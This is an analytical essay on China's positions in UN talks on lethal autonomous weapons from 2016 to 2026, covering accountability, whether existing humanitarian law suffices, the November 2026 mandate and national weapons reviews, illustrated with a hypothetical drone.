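The paragraph on incidents would matter most to the guards' families. By September the chair had removed the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action. Britain pointed out that the sentence no longer had an object, leaving no indication of what states' mechanisms for incidents should do. It suggested adding "addressing", which is grammatical but much weaker than "investigation". The United States objected that "must" should be kept for existing legal duties, and that this wasn't one.

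Accountability also depended on a subparagraph elsewhere in the draft, on whether people can reconstruct what a weapon did. Nottingham University proposed defining traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. For the cash van, that would mean a file with the picture, the software's reason for the match and the time the operator looked at it. Pakistan said it did not see how states could ensure accountability without traceability. Israel and the United States wanted to delete the subparagraph, and Israel argued that the standard was unclear. Two days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had asked states to keep traceability and the measures on accountability. She had also wanted weapons to be explainable, but the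 chair's new draft no longer required this.

Pakistan was right about the connection. Without a record, an investigator has only the operator's memory of fifteen seconds, and the operator has an incentive to remember them in his own favour.

China made no proposal on the five paragraphs about responsibility and accountability that day. Its delegate spoke before the group turned to individual paragraphs and said only that the chair had yet to address some of China's concerns about the report. China was waiting to speak on the paragraph that included traceability, but the chair postponed the discussion before China's turn. The UN's disarmament office lists no Chinese working paper among the documents for the year's two sessions (UNODA, 2026). China may have raised responsibility in the informal negotiations, which have no public transcript.

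China may have stayed silent in the open sitting because it was content with the draft. The passage relied on each state's own mechanisms and on law that already applied to that state, which was close to what China had asked for since 2021. When China welcomed the adopted report the following week, it made no reservation about who answers for harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

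## Whether China thinks existing humanitarian law is enough

In 2026 China seemed content to let existing law determine who is responsible for harm. It is harder to tell whether China thinks that law is also enough to govern the weapons themselves, because that depends on three separate questions.

- Does IHL apply to autonomous weapons?
- Can an army use them and still comply with IHL?
- Do states need new rules?

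A government can give a different answer to each of these questions. IHL applies to the drone over the road because an army launched it in an armed conflict. Whether the commander can comply depends on the road, the traffic and the length of the flight. Even if she can, other governments might want a treaty that forbids such flights over towns, so that civilians don't have to depend on her estimate.

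### China's answers from 2016 to 2025

In December 2016 China wrote that IHL should govern the use of LAWS "in principle", and it named the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their two Additional Protocols of 1977. The phrase "in principle" can leave room for exceptions. But China followed it with a list of "considerable uncertainties" that all concern how to apply the law, so it probably meant that IHL covers these weapons but is hard to apply to them. It listed three problems:

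- Distinction: it "remains doubtful" whether such a weapon can tell civilians from combatants.
- Proportionality: such a weapon "is incapable of proportionate decisions".
- Accountability: it is difficult to hold anyone to account for the weapon's use.

China stated its point about proportionality without expressing uncertainty. It gave two answers on distinction, the second a paragraph later, when it wrote that LAWS "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". If the proportionality point and this second answer are both true, it is hard to see how an army could lawfully let such a weapon choose targets near civilians. China didn't think national weapons reviews could resolve these concerns. Its clearest statement that existing law is not enough was its support for a binding protocol "to fill the legal gap".

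China was less categorical a year later. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reported its view that states should prohibit autonomous weapons if the weapons can't meet the requirements of IHL. Brazil, Cuba and Pakistan told the same meeting that compliance was impossible, which is roughly what China had written about proportionality. China's condition put it closer to France, which said it could not consider deploying such weapons until someone had proved that they could comply. China still supported a binding ban. It warned states not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten" and wanted a "fundamental solution from preventative diplomacy".

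In its position paper of April 2018, as Kania quotes it, China asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". Considering whether norms apply is weaker than saying that they do, and "general legal norms" is vague. China also wanted no "pre-set premises or prejudged outcome" that might hold back AI, so it may have worried more about overly broad law than about gaps in the law. Within days the Chinese delegation was more specific and proposed a ban on use. In 2019 China accepted the expert group's Guiding Principles, which begin by affirming that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to all weapons systems. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (December 2021) counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law, with the note "on use only".

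China's working paper of July 2022 gave different answers for different weapons, proposing a ban on those with all five characteristics and national measures for acceptable ones. It also suggested that the international community "could consider formulating ethical norms as a priority". China's reason was the speed of technical change, presumably because governments can agree on norms faster than on a treaty. It may have meant only that the norms were urgent, not that they should replace law. But it also wrote that countries should observe "national or regional ethical norms", so opposing armies could follow different norms. In 2017 Algeria had argued for the opposite order, with a binding ban first and other mechanisms afterwards.

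By October 2025 China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states had agreed on working characterisations and on the scope of regulation. In the speech setting out this position, it also called for constant improvement of the legal instruments on conventional arms and promoted an initiative to renew governments' commitment to IHL, which it had launched in September 2024 with the ICRC, France and other countries. Its support for a new instrument is compatible with urging states to obey existing law.

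| Date | Does IHL apply? | Can the weapons comply? | Are new rules needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Yes, "in principle" | Doubtful on distinction; no on proportionality | Yes, a protocol on use |
| November 2017 | Yes | Perhaps not, in which case states should prohibit them | Yes, a binding ban |
| April 2018 | States should consider it fully | Concern about distinction | None in the paper; days later, a ban on use |
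| July 2022 | Yes | Acceptable weapons must | A ban on weapons with all five characteristics; national measures and ethical norms for the rest |
| October 2025 | Yes, to military AI in general | Countries should ensure that they do | A binding instrument, when conditions are mature |

### The blinding laser model

In both 2016 and 2022, China cited the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as an example to follow. The protocol, adopted in 1995, bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids governments to transfer them to anyone. Armies may keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, which can also damage eyes, if the armies take feasible precautions against blinding people. The protocol doesn't expressly ban the development or production of blinding lasers.

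This is a good match for China's 2022 scheme, which would ban one narrow class of weapon and leave related weapons in service. It may also explain why China wanted in 2018 to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, although the laser protocol goes further and bans transfers. China also seems to have borrowed the protocol's drafting method. In August 2026 it asked the expert group to describe LAWS as weapons "designed to be used to kill people", a test of the designer's purpose like the one in the laser protocol. That test is easier to apply to a laser, whose power and optics give some indication of what it is for, than to a drone, which could switch from hunting tanks to hunting people with only a new target profile.

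The laser protocol also undermines China's insistence, since 2016, that states must agree on a definition before anything else. Acheson reports that Egypt pointed out in 2017 that states had no agreed definition of blinding lasers when they set out to ban them. Algeria added that the ban had not harmed the civilian laser industry, which partly answers China's worry that broad rules would restrict peaceful technology.

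China could reply that permanent blindness is a fairly definite injury, whereas autonomy is a matter of degree, so negotiators have more to settle. That difference does make the laser protocol a weaker model for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that states have to finish the definition before they begin to negotiate.

### What a ban on indiscriminate weapons would add

A weapon with all five characteristics kills indiscriminately. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and the rule also binds states outside that treaty as customary law. Using an indiscriminate weapon would be illegal even without the other four characteristics, for example if someone could switch the weapon off. China's ban would therefore largely restate existing law on the use of these weapons.

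Before 1995, governments disagreed about whether the general rule against unnecessary suffering forbade blinding an enemy soldier. The laser protocol settled the question for lasers designed to blind. Governments do not similarly disagree about whether existing law forbids a machine that kills regardless of target.

A ban that restates the law can still be useful. IHL mostly governs what armies do in war, so a treaty could go further by stopping governments from building the banned weapons in peacetime or selling them. A ban on use alone, which China proposed in 2018, would lose most of that benefit. In 2022 China wrote of an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which could cover development and sale, but China didn't say so. A protocol would also give states a text they could later extend to harder cases, if they all agreed.

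The ban China proposed in 2022 doesn't cover a munition that loses its radio link in flight. International humanitarian law doesn't specify how long a commander can rely on an estimate of civilian harm, and China would leave that to each country. The problems with distinction, proportionality and accountability that China called a legal gap in 2016 are therefore most serious in practice for weapons outside its proposed ban.

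Kania offers one possible explanation for this, writing that the Chinese military has traditionally treated international law as a field of "legal warfare", in which it tries to gain "legal principle superiority" and restrict an adversary through law. This explains China's speeches in favour of a ban better than it explains the 2022 proposal. A ban that covers hardly any weapons would restrict the American army no more than the Chinese one, so China would gain little from it except a better reputation.

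### Are these positions consistent?

China has been consistent about whether IHL applies, apart from its vague wording in April 2018. Its views on whether autonomous weapons can comply with IHL are harder to reconcile. In 2016 it wrote that LAWS couldn't make proportionate decisions, but in 2022 it accepted that weapons with "a high degree of autonomy" could comply with the principle of proportionality.

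Part of the explanation is that by 2018 China used "LAWS" only for an extreme class of weapon. China may also have been thinking of decisions made by a commander rather than by the weapon. A drone can't weigh the lives of people on a bus against the value of destroying a tank, but a commander can before launch, and her estimate may still be valid when the weapon strikes. This second explanation fits China's emphasis on human control, although China has never set it out.

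China's position on new rules has changed less than the phrase "when the conditions are mature" suggests. In 2016 China attached no condition to the protocol itself, but it called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing everything else about LAWS. In 2025 it asked for much the same agreement on definition and scope.

In 2017 China wanted safeguards in place before autonomous weapons caused harm. In 2025 it treated the matter as less urgent and was prepared to wait, although the weapons were much closer to general use by then. In August 2026 the ICRC described them as "already a reality".

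The conditions China set in 2025 were also closer to being met a year later. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a working characterisation of LAWS, which is almost exactly what China had asked for, although the scope of regulation remained open. China still abstained on 29 October on the UN resolution that called for negotiations. The characterisation was provisional: the group had recommended its text "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to a United Nations transcript. China could cite that as a reason for abstaining, but it had itself chosen the term "working characterisation", which is provisional by nature.

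Together, the texts suggest that China now thinks existing law is enough for most autonomous weapons, as long as each country adds its own measures and some ethical norms. China would add a treaty for an extreme class of weapon, where existing law is already clearest. It has never withdrawn its 2016 statement about a legal gap, but it did not repeat it in the 2022 paper or the 2025 speech.

### The American and Russian case for existing law

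Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. In September 2026 it told the Preparatory Committee that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that LAWS have big advantages that could reduce the harm their use causes. The United States also opposes a ban, and in 2017 it mentioned less collateral damage as one benefit of autonomy. But it accepts that states could usefully agree on non-binding guidance. It proposed a code of conduct in 2021, and The Straits Times reports that in 2026 it proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument.

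The best argument that existing IHL is enough is that it regulates what people do to other people, whatever machine they use, so it can govern weapons its drafters never imagined. IHL already forbids a commander to launch a drone that she expects to cause excessive civilian harm. A treaty that also forbids a launch when she has good reason to expect a lawful strike may leave her with a less accurate weapon.

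Rules about a particular technology can also have unintended effects. For example, a treaty banning weapons that change their aim after launch without human approval would also ban a missile whose software steers it into an empty field when a child runs towards the target.

But no government at the 2017 meeting disputed that IHL applies to these weapons, and law can apply to an activity without regulating it well enough. The argument also assumes that the commander can predict what the weapon will do, which the Red Cross disputes.

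### The Red Cross's case for new rules

IHL places duties on the people who plan and launch an attack, but users of autonomous weapons often lack the information they need to carry out those duties. A News reports that the ICRC has warned that the rules protecting civilians are hard to follow when a weapon's effects are difficult to predict and limit. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* adds that recognising surrender and assessing expected civilian harm require judgement in context. So IHL could apply in full to an attack even though the person who must obey it can't tell whether she is complying.

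Limits on where an autonomous weapon operates and for how long would work roughly like speed limits. A law against dangerous driving already covers someone who speeds past a school, but governments also set speed limits because drivers can follow a number more easily than a standard and the police can check it. Any fixed limit will sometimes forbid a safe attack, just as a speed limit applies on an empty road at night.

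The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those designed or used to target people directly. Some of the criticism of China's proposed ban also applies to the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons, since IHL already prohibits attacks whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. But the ICRC's ban would cover more weapons than China's, because a weapon can follow a target profile and still behave unpredictably.

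A ban on targeting people would clearly be new law. Soldiers may currently attack enemy soldiers who have not surrendered and are not out of action through wounds or sickness, so the ban would forbid some lawful attacks. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for this ban to be added to the prohibitions in the elements text, but said the addition could wait for negotiations. China did not propose such a ban in its 2022 paper.

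Supporters of a treaty also worry that governments will interpret general rules differently. Austria warned the Preparatory Committee about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other organisations, warned that widespread deployment could weaken long-standing legal restraints. China's proposal to let countries decide their own measures for acceptable weapons would produce the differences Austria warned about.

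The American argument is most convincing for short engagements in places with few civilians, where a commander can predict nearly everything that matters. The Red Cross's argument is stronger for long searches in populated areas. China has acknowledged this kind of difference by asking for "tiered and categorized regulation", so it could accept international limits on the riskier uses without abandoning its own reasoning.

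### The Review Conference decision of 21 November 2026

When the Review Conference met, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on LAWS, proposed 15 negotiating days a year and a "draft protocol" by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States preferred its five-year process.

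The conference finished shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after overnight talks failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day. The parties kept Schialer's 2028 deadline but not his draft protocol, and told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

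According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the verb "negotiate". It suggests that states have decided to make an agreement, whereas a group can "elaborate" a text that never becomes binding.

The mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open. A News reports that the expert group will make recommendations on that status, including whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

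The decision doesn't settle whether existing law is enough. Thöni said the work would clarify "which weapons can be prohibited under international humanitarian law" and which weapons states can only regulate. This resembles China's division of weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. But the United States could take "prohibited under international humanitarian law" to mean weapons the law already forbids, while Austria could take it to mean weapons a new protocol would ban. Thöni was also speaking to reporters, so his explanation carries less weight than the mandate's text.

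There is little evidence of what China said that week. Antena 3 lists it among the states that expressed "support or readiness" for a new protocol, but does not quote a Chinese delegate or specify which of the two China expressed. The list is also rather imprecise, since it includes European and NATO states in general, though the same article describes Britain, France and Germany as opposed to a new binding law. Readiness would fit both China's position in 2025 and an abstention three weeks earlier. The article adds that, according to the United States, Xi and Trump discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons in meetings that week.

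In September China had asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, and the decision included one. The mandate doesn't commit China to a binding instrument or require it to explain what mature conditions would look like. China will have to take a position when the expert group makes its recommendation on legal status, unless another state blocks that recommendation first.

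## National weapons reviews and what China expects of them

China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. Most countries must already take one such measure, a weapons review, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to examine whether new weapons are legal. A good review makes someone ask hard questions about a drone before it is used, but people outside the army may not find out if a review is poor.

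### What Article 36 requires

A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies to governments that buy drones abroad as well as those that build them, and it begins when a weapon is still being studied.

The words "some or all" mean that a reviewer can find a weapon unlawful in every use or only in some. A laser designed to blind people is unlawful in every use. The road drone might be lawful over a desert track but unlawful over a market town, so the reviewer would approve it with conditions. Most autonomous weapons probably need this conditional approval, which is useful only if the commander who plans the attack receives the conditions.

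Article 36 doesn't specify who should conduct the review or by what method, doesn't define "new", and doesn't oblige a government to publish the result or show it to anyone.

China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. Ukraine warned the expert group against inferring much from membership. Its delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to a United Nations (2026) machine transcript of the afternoon sitting on 2 September. China's membership therefore shows that it has a duty to conduct reviews, but very little about how well it conducts them.

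The expert group's Guiding Principle (e), which China accepted in 2019 along with the other ten, repeats most of Article 36. It begins with the words "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", which let governments outside the protocol accept it without conceding that they are obliged to review new weapons.

### From design to fielding

A thorough review of the road drone would follow the weapon through four stages.

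- *Study*: the army has only a proposal. A lawyer can already point out that the drone will need limits on time and area, and engineers can add these cheaply.
- *Development*: engineers test the software. The lawyer asks how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and in what light, weather and traffic they measured this.
- *Acquisition*: the lawyer compares the finished drone with the law and approves it for flights of up to forty minutes over roads with little civilian traffic.
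- *Fielding*: the army puts those conditions into its manuals and teaches them to commanders and operators.

In its note for a side event that UNODA lists for March 2026, SIPRI places legal reviews in the procurement phase, when armies also specify how people and machines will interact. This is a sensible time for a review because a buyer has the most power over a manufacturer just before signing the contract. But a lawyer who first sees the drone then may find that its design is flawed and that the army has already spent most of the money.

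Even a good review covers only the uses the army expects. The reviewer doesn't know who will be near the target on the day of a particular attack, so the commander still has to decide whether that attack is lawful.

### An update to the drone

Suppose the lawyer approves the drone after trials in which it recognises 70 of 100 armoured vehicles and mistakes one farm lorry in 100 for a target. The enemy then starts covering its vehicles with tarpaulins. The engineers update the drone to rely less on a vehicle's shape and more on its heat. The drone now recognises 90 of 100 armoured vehicles but mistakes six farm lorries in 100 for targets.

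If 50 lorries use the road during a flight, the expected number of false matches rises from 0.5 to 3. The drone's name, warhead and range are the same, and a soldier unpacking it would notice no difference. But it will now probably misidentify at least one lorry on such a flight, which the version the lawyer approved probably would not have done.

The army can hold back a software update until somebody has tested it, but a drone that retrains itself on pictures from its own flights changes without a release to hold back. After a month, a fleet of 200 drones could be running 200 slightly different programs, none of them the one the lawyer approved. The army could prevent this by allowing changes only through tested updates, though its drones would then adapt to the enemy more slowly.

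China's 2022 paper addresses the extreme version of this problem by listing learning beyond human expectations ("evolution") as one of five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. A drone that learns within expectations could still be acceptable, though it would be no less dangerous to the farm lorries. On 1 September 2026, China also had doubts about a measure requiring a person to approve substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission. Without that approval, an army would depend even more on its reviewers to notice what had changed.

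### Which changes should trigger a new review

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* mentions concerns some participants raised in January that AI systems are continuously updated, and a request that modifications lead to new training and technical support. A few participants also objected that the draft treated reviews, testing and training as recommendations. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) made the same objection about reviews, which Article 36 already makes compulsory for states bound by it.

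By September the paragraph on reviews used the word "must". Its first part followed Article 36 and encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily. The second part, which drew most of the dispute, required a further review when a change to an existing weapon made a "substantial" difference to how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or to its anticipated effects.

| Proposed trigger | Support | Would the drone's update count? |
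|---|---|---|
| A "substantial" change | Draft of 2 September; Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about the word | Arguable, since an error rate of 6% may still sound low |
| A "material" change | Britain and Mozambique; the chair adopted it on 3 September | Yes, if it could alter the reviewer's conclusion |
| A substantial change in the circumstances in which armies can lawfully use the weapon | An earlier American suggestion, which Brazil recalled on 3 September | Yes, if the reviewer would now rule out roads with farm traffic |
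| No clause on modifications | The United States and, apparently, Russia | Only if the updated drone counts as a "new" weapon |

Britain argued that materiality is a more familiar standard in legal reviews. It is also the better test, because a material fact, in the usual legal sense, is one that could affect a decision. A change to one line of code might be material if it doubles the number of lorries a drone attacks, while a complete rewrite of the map display might not be. The chair, in den Bosch, replaced "substantially" because he thought it carried "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity", according to a United Nations transcript.

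The American suggestion addresses what matters even more directly, but it is hard to apply in practice. An army can't know whether an update has changed the circumstances of lawful use until somebody has examined it, and that examination is most of the work of a review. The word "material" raises a milder form of the same problem. An army could avoid this problem by testing every update on the same set of pictures and sending the update to the lawyer whenever the error rate passed a fixed limit.

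Ukraine objected to merging the two parts of the paragraph, because one covers new weapons and the other covers modifications to weapons already in service. Spain, Peru and Panama also wanted to keep the part on modifications. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that reviews of modified weapons ensure "continued" compliance with the law.

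The next day, according to a United Nations transcript, the United States said it could not accept the part on modifications, referring to explanations it had given at previous meetings. Its position is a little surprising, because the Pentagon's directive already requires new approvals after such changes. But the United States can waive or rewrite that directive, and an international text that uses the word "must" is harder to change.

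Britain had a narrower objection to the draft's wording, which would be easy to fix. The draft called for reviewing whether a *modification* complied with IHL, but a few lines of code can't carry out an attack on their own, so the reviewer should assess whether the modified weapon can still be used lawfully.

Delegations also disagreed about which states are obliged to conduct reviews. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, wanted to delete the phrase taken from Article 36. It also asked the chair, Robert in den Bosch, to restore the qualifier "as appropriate", which he had just removed. The United States proposed deleting "must", and India wanted to refer to states' "existing" obligations. Switzerland answered that the group should not dilute what it had adopted in Guiding Principle (e). Ukraine had gone further on 2 September, calling reviews an "emerging standard of international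 law" that the text could help develop, an outcome Türkiye wanted to avoid.

On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye read out its understanding of the text. According to a United Nations transcript, it listed the paragraph on reviews among those that still contained "must", and said that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. "Must" was therefore still in the text on the final evening. Türkiye did not mention modifications, so its statement isn't evidence that the clause on them was still there too.

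### How realistic the tests have to be

The paragraph on reviews used "must", but the one on testing used "should". In practice, a review depends on testing, because a lawyer can't judge the drone without test figures from the engineers.

Several delegations wanted the draft to require "realistic" simulations. Australia thought these would give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement about using it. Ukraine said they must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", since other methods can sometimes establish how a weapon will perform. On 3 September, Russia offered a shorter sentence that kept the reference to realistic simulations.

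Utrecht University noted that the draft no longer required testing in "variable" environments. It warned that this would allow tests in a limited range of places unlike those where armies use the weapon. For example, a drone's makers could test it over a desert, report excellent results and sell it to an army that fights among farms. The university suggested "representative and anticipated operational environments", which is close to wording from the ICRC that Mexico, Singapore and Panama supported.

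Under that wording, the desert tests would be inadequate, but the review would still depend on what the testers anticipate. If the engineers who wrote the update also built the simulation, and none of them thought of lorries with tarpaulins, the drone would pass. A separate testing team and records from real flights would help. Utrecht University also proposed that states keep operational logs sufficient to "recount and review" how a weapon functioned. A reviewer could use them to check whether the error rate on the road matched the one in the trials.

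Delegations also argued about how predictable a weapon has to be. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and Pakistan, which strongly supported keeping the word "predictable", agreed that nobody could achieve it. Australia sensibly wanted systems to be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to keep their effects within IHL. Under that standard, a drone could misidentify some lorries, but the commander must know roughly how many.

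### What China has said about reviews

China did not speak at the afternoon meeting on 2 September. Many delegations had discussed these paragraphs that morning, so its silence is weak evidence of indifference. The next day, In den Bosch postponed the debate on testing before China's turn came, so China's papers are the main source for its position.

In 2016 China doubted that national reviews could resolve its concerns about LAWS. It was more favourable in its position paper of April 2018, which said that reviews helped to prevent the misuse of technology and reduce harm to civilians. Reviews can plausibly reduce harm to civilians, because a reviewer can reject a drone that confuses lorries with tanks. They do less to prevent misuse, which usually happens after approval, when somebody ignores the conditions. China evidently didn't think reviews were enough for every weapon, since it proposed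 its ban on use within days of the paper.

In its 2021 position paper, China asked countries to ensure that "new weapons and their methods or means of warfare" comply with IHL. The phrase is very close to Article 36, but China left out the duty to determine whether a new weapon's use would be prohibited, and it named no procedure. China also called for a better ability to assess the security of AI and asked countries to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. Withholding the drone's update until somebody had tested it would fit that advice.

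The 2022 working paper doesn't mention weapons reviews, but China did want regulation to vary with the scenario and the degree of autonomy. A reviewer does roughly the same thing when approving a drone for one kind of road and not another. In its November 2025 paper, China again asked that the development and use of military AI comply with IHL.

China has consistently asked for the result that a weapons review is supposed to produce, but has seldom discussed the review itself. Article 36 still binds China, but these papers don't explain when a Chinese reviewer would have to review an updated drone again, or whether the reviewer could stop the army from buying it.

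### Can anyone check from outside?

Little is publicly known about how China's military, the People's Liberation Army, conducts its reviews. Gerald Mako criticizes this in his Lieber Institute article, and his criticism applies to the whole system of self-assessment. The state that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful, and outsiders have almost no way to verify its decision. Investigators and courts usually become involved after a strike, whereas a review is supposed to prevent one.

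The objection is especially serious for China's approach. If states had agreed on a maximum flight time for the drone, an outsider could sometimes tell from a wreck or a radar track that an army had exceeded it. With national measures alone, an outsider would have to know what the reviewer was told, what the reviewer concluded and whether anyone followed that conclusion.

Other major powers are secretive too, which is a fair defence against singling China out. But the people on the road have no more reason to trust a review they can't see when several armies keep theirs secret.

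The other reply is that states can compare their review methods without revealing their weapons. Delegations have discussed this for years. *Crunch Time* (2019), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes a summary of earlier talks that underlined the need for best practices and information sharing, including on Article 36 reviews. The summary also records a view that no further legal measures were needed because IHL already applied in full. States that hold this view have a particular reason to share information, because they are asking others to rely on reviews instead of a treaty.

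Reaching Critical Will lists 2018 papers by Argentina, on strengthening review mechanisms, and by Australia, on its own review process. Government experts have also met since 2023 to share their national practices. In September 2026, Britain told the expert group that voluntary exchange was the most valuable part of the first clause on reviews because it could build international confidence in the standards states apply.

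China has some commitment to this idea. In 2022 it supported exchanges on risk mitigation through case studies, scenario workshops and "practice exchanges", and a weapons review is arguably a way of mitigating risk. A workshop could use an invented weapon so nobody had to discuss a real one. Reviewers from China, the United States and Australia could each receive the drone's update and its trial results, and explain whether they would require a new review and what conditions they would set. This would not conflict with Türkiye's insistence that nothing in the elements text requires states to share source code or training data.

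Such an exercise would show whether Chinese reviewers ask the right questions, but not whether they ask them about China's own drones or what happens when the answer is unwelcome. China could make that easier to judge by publishing who conducts its reviews, which changes to a weapon reopen a review, and whether a reviewer can block a purchase.
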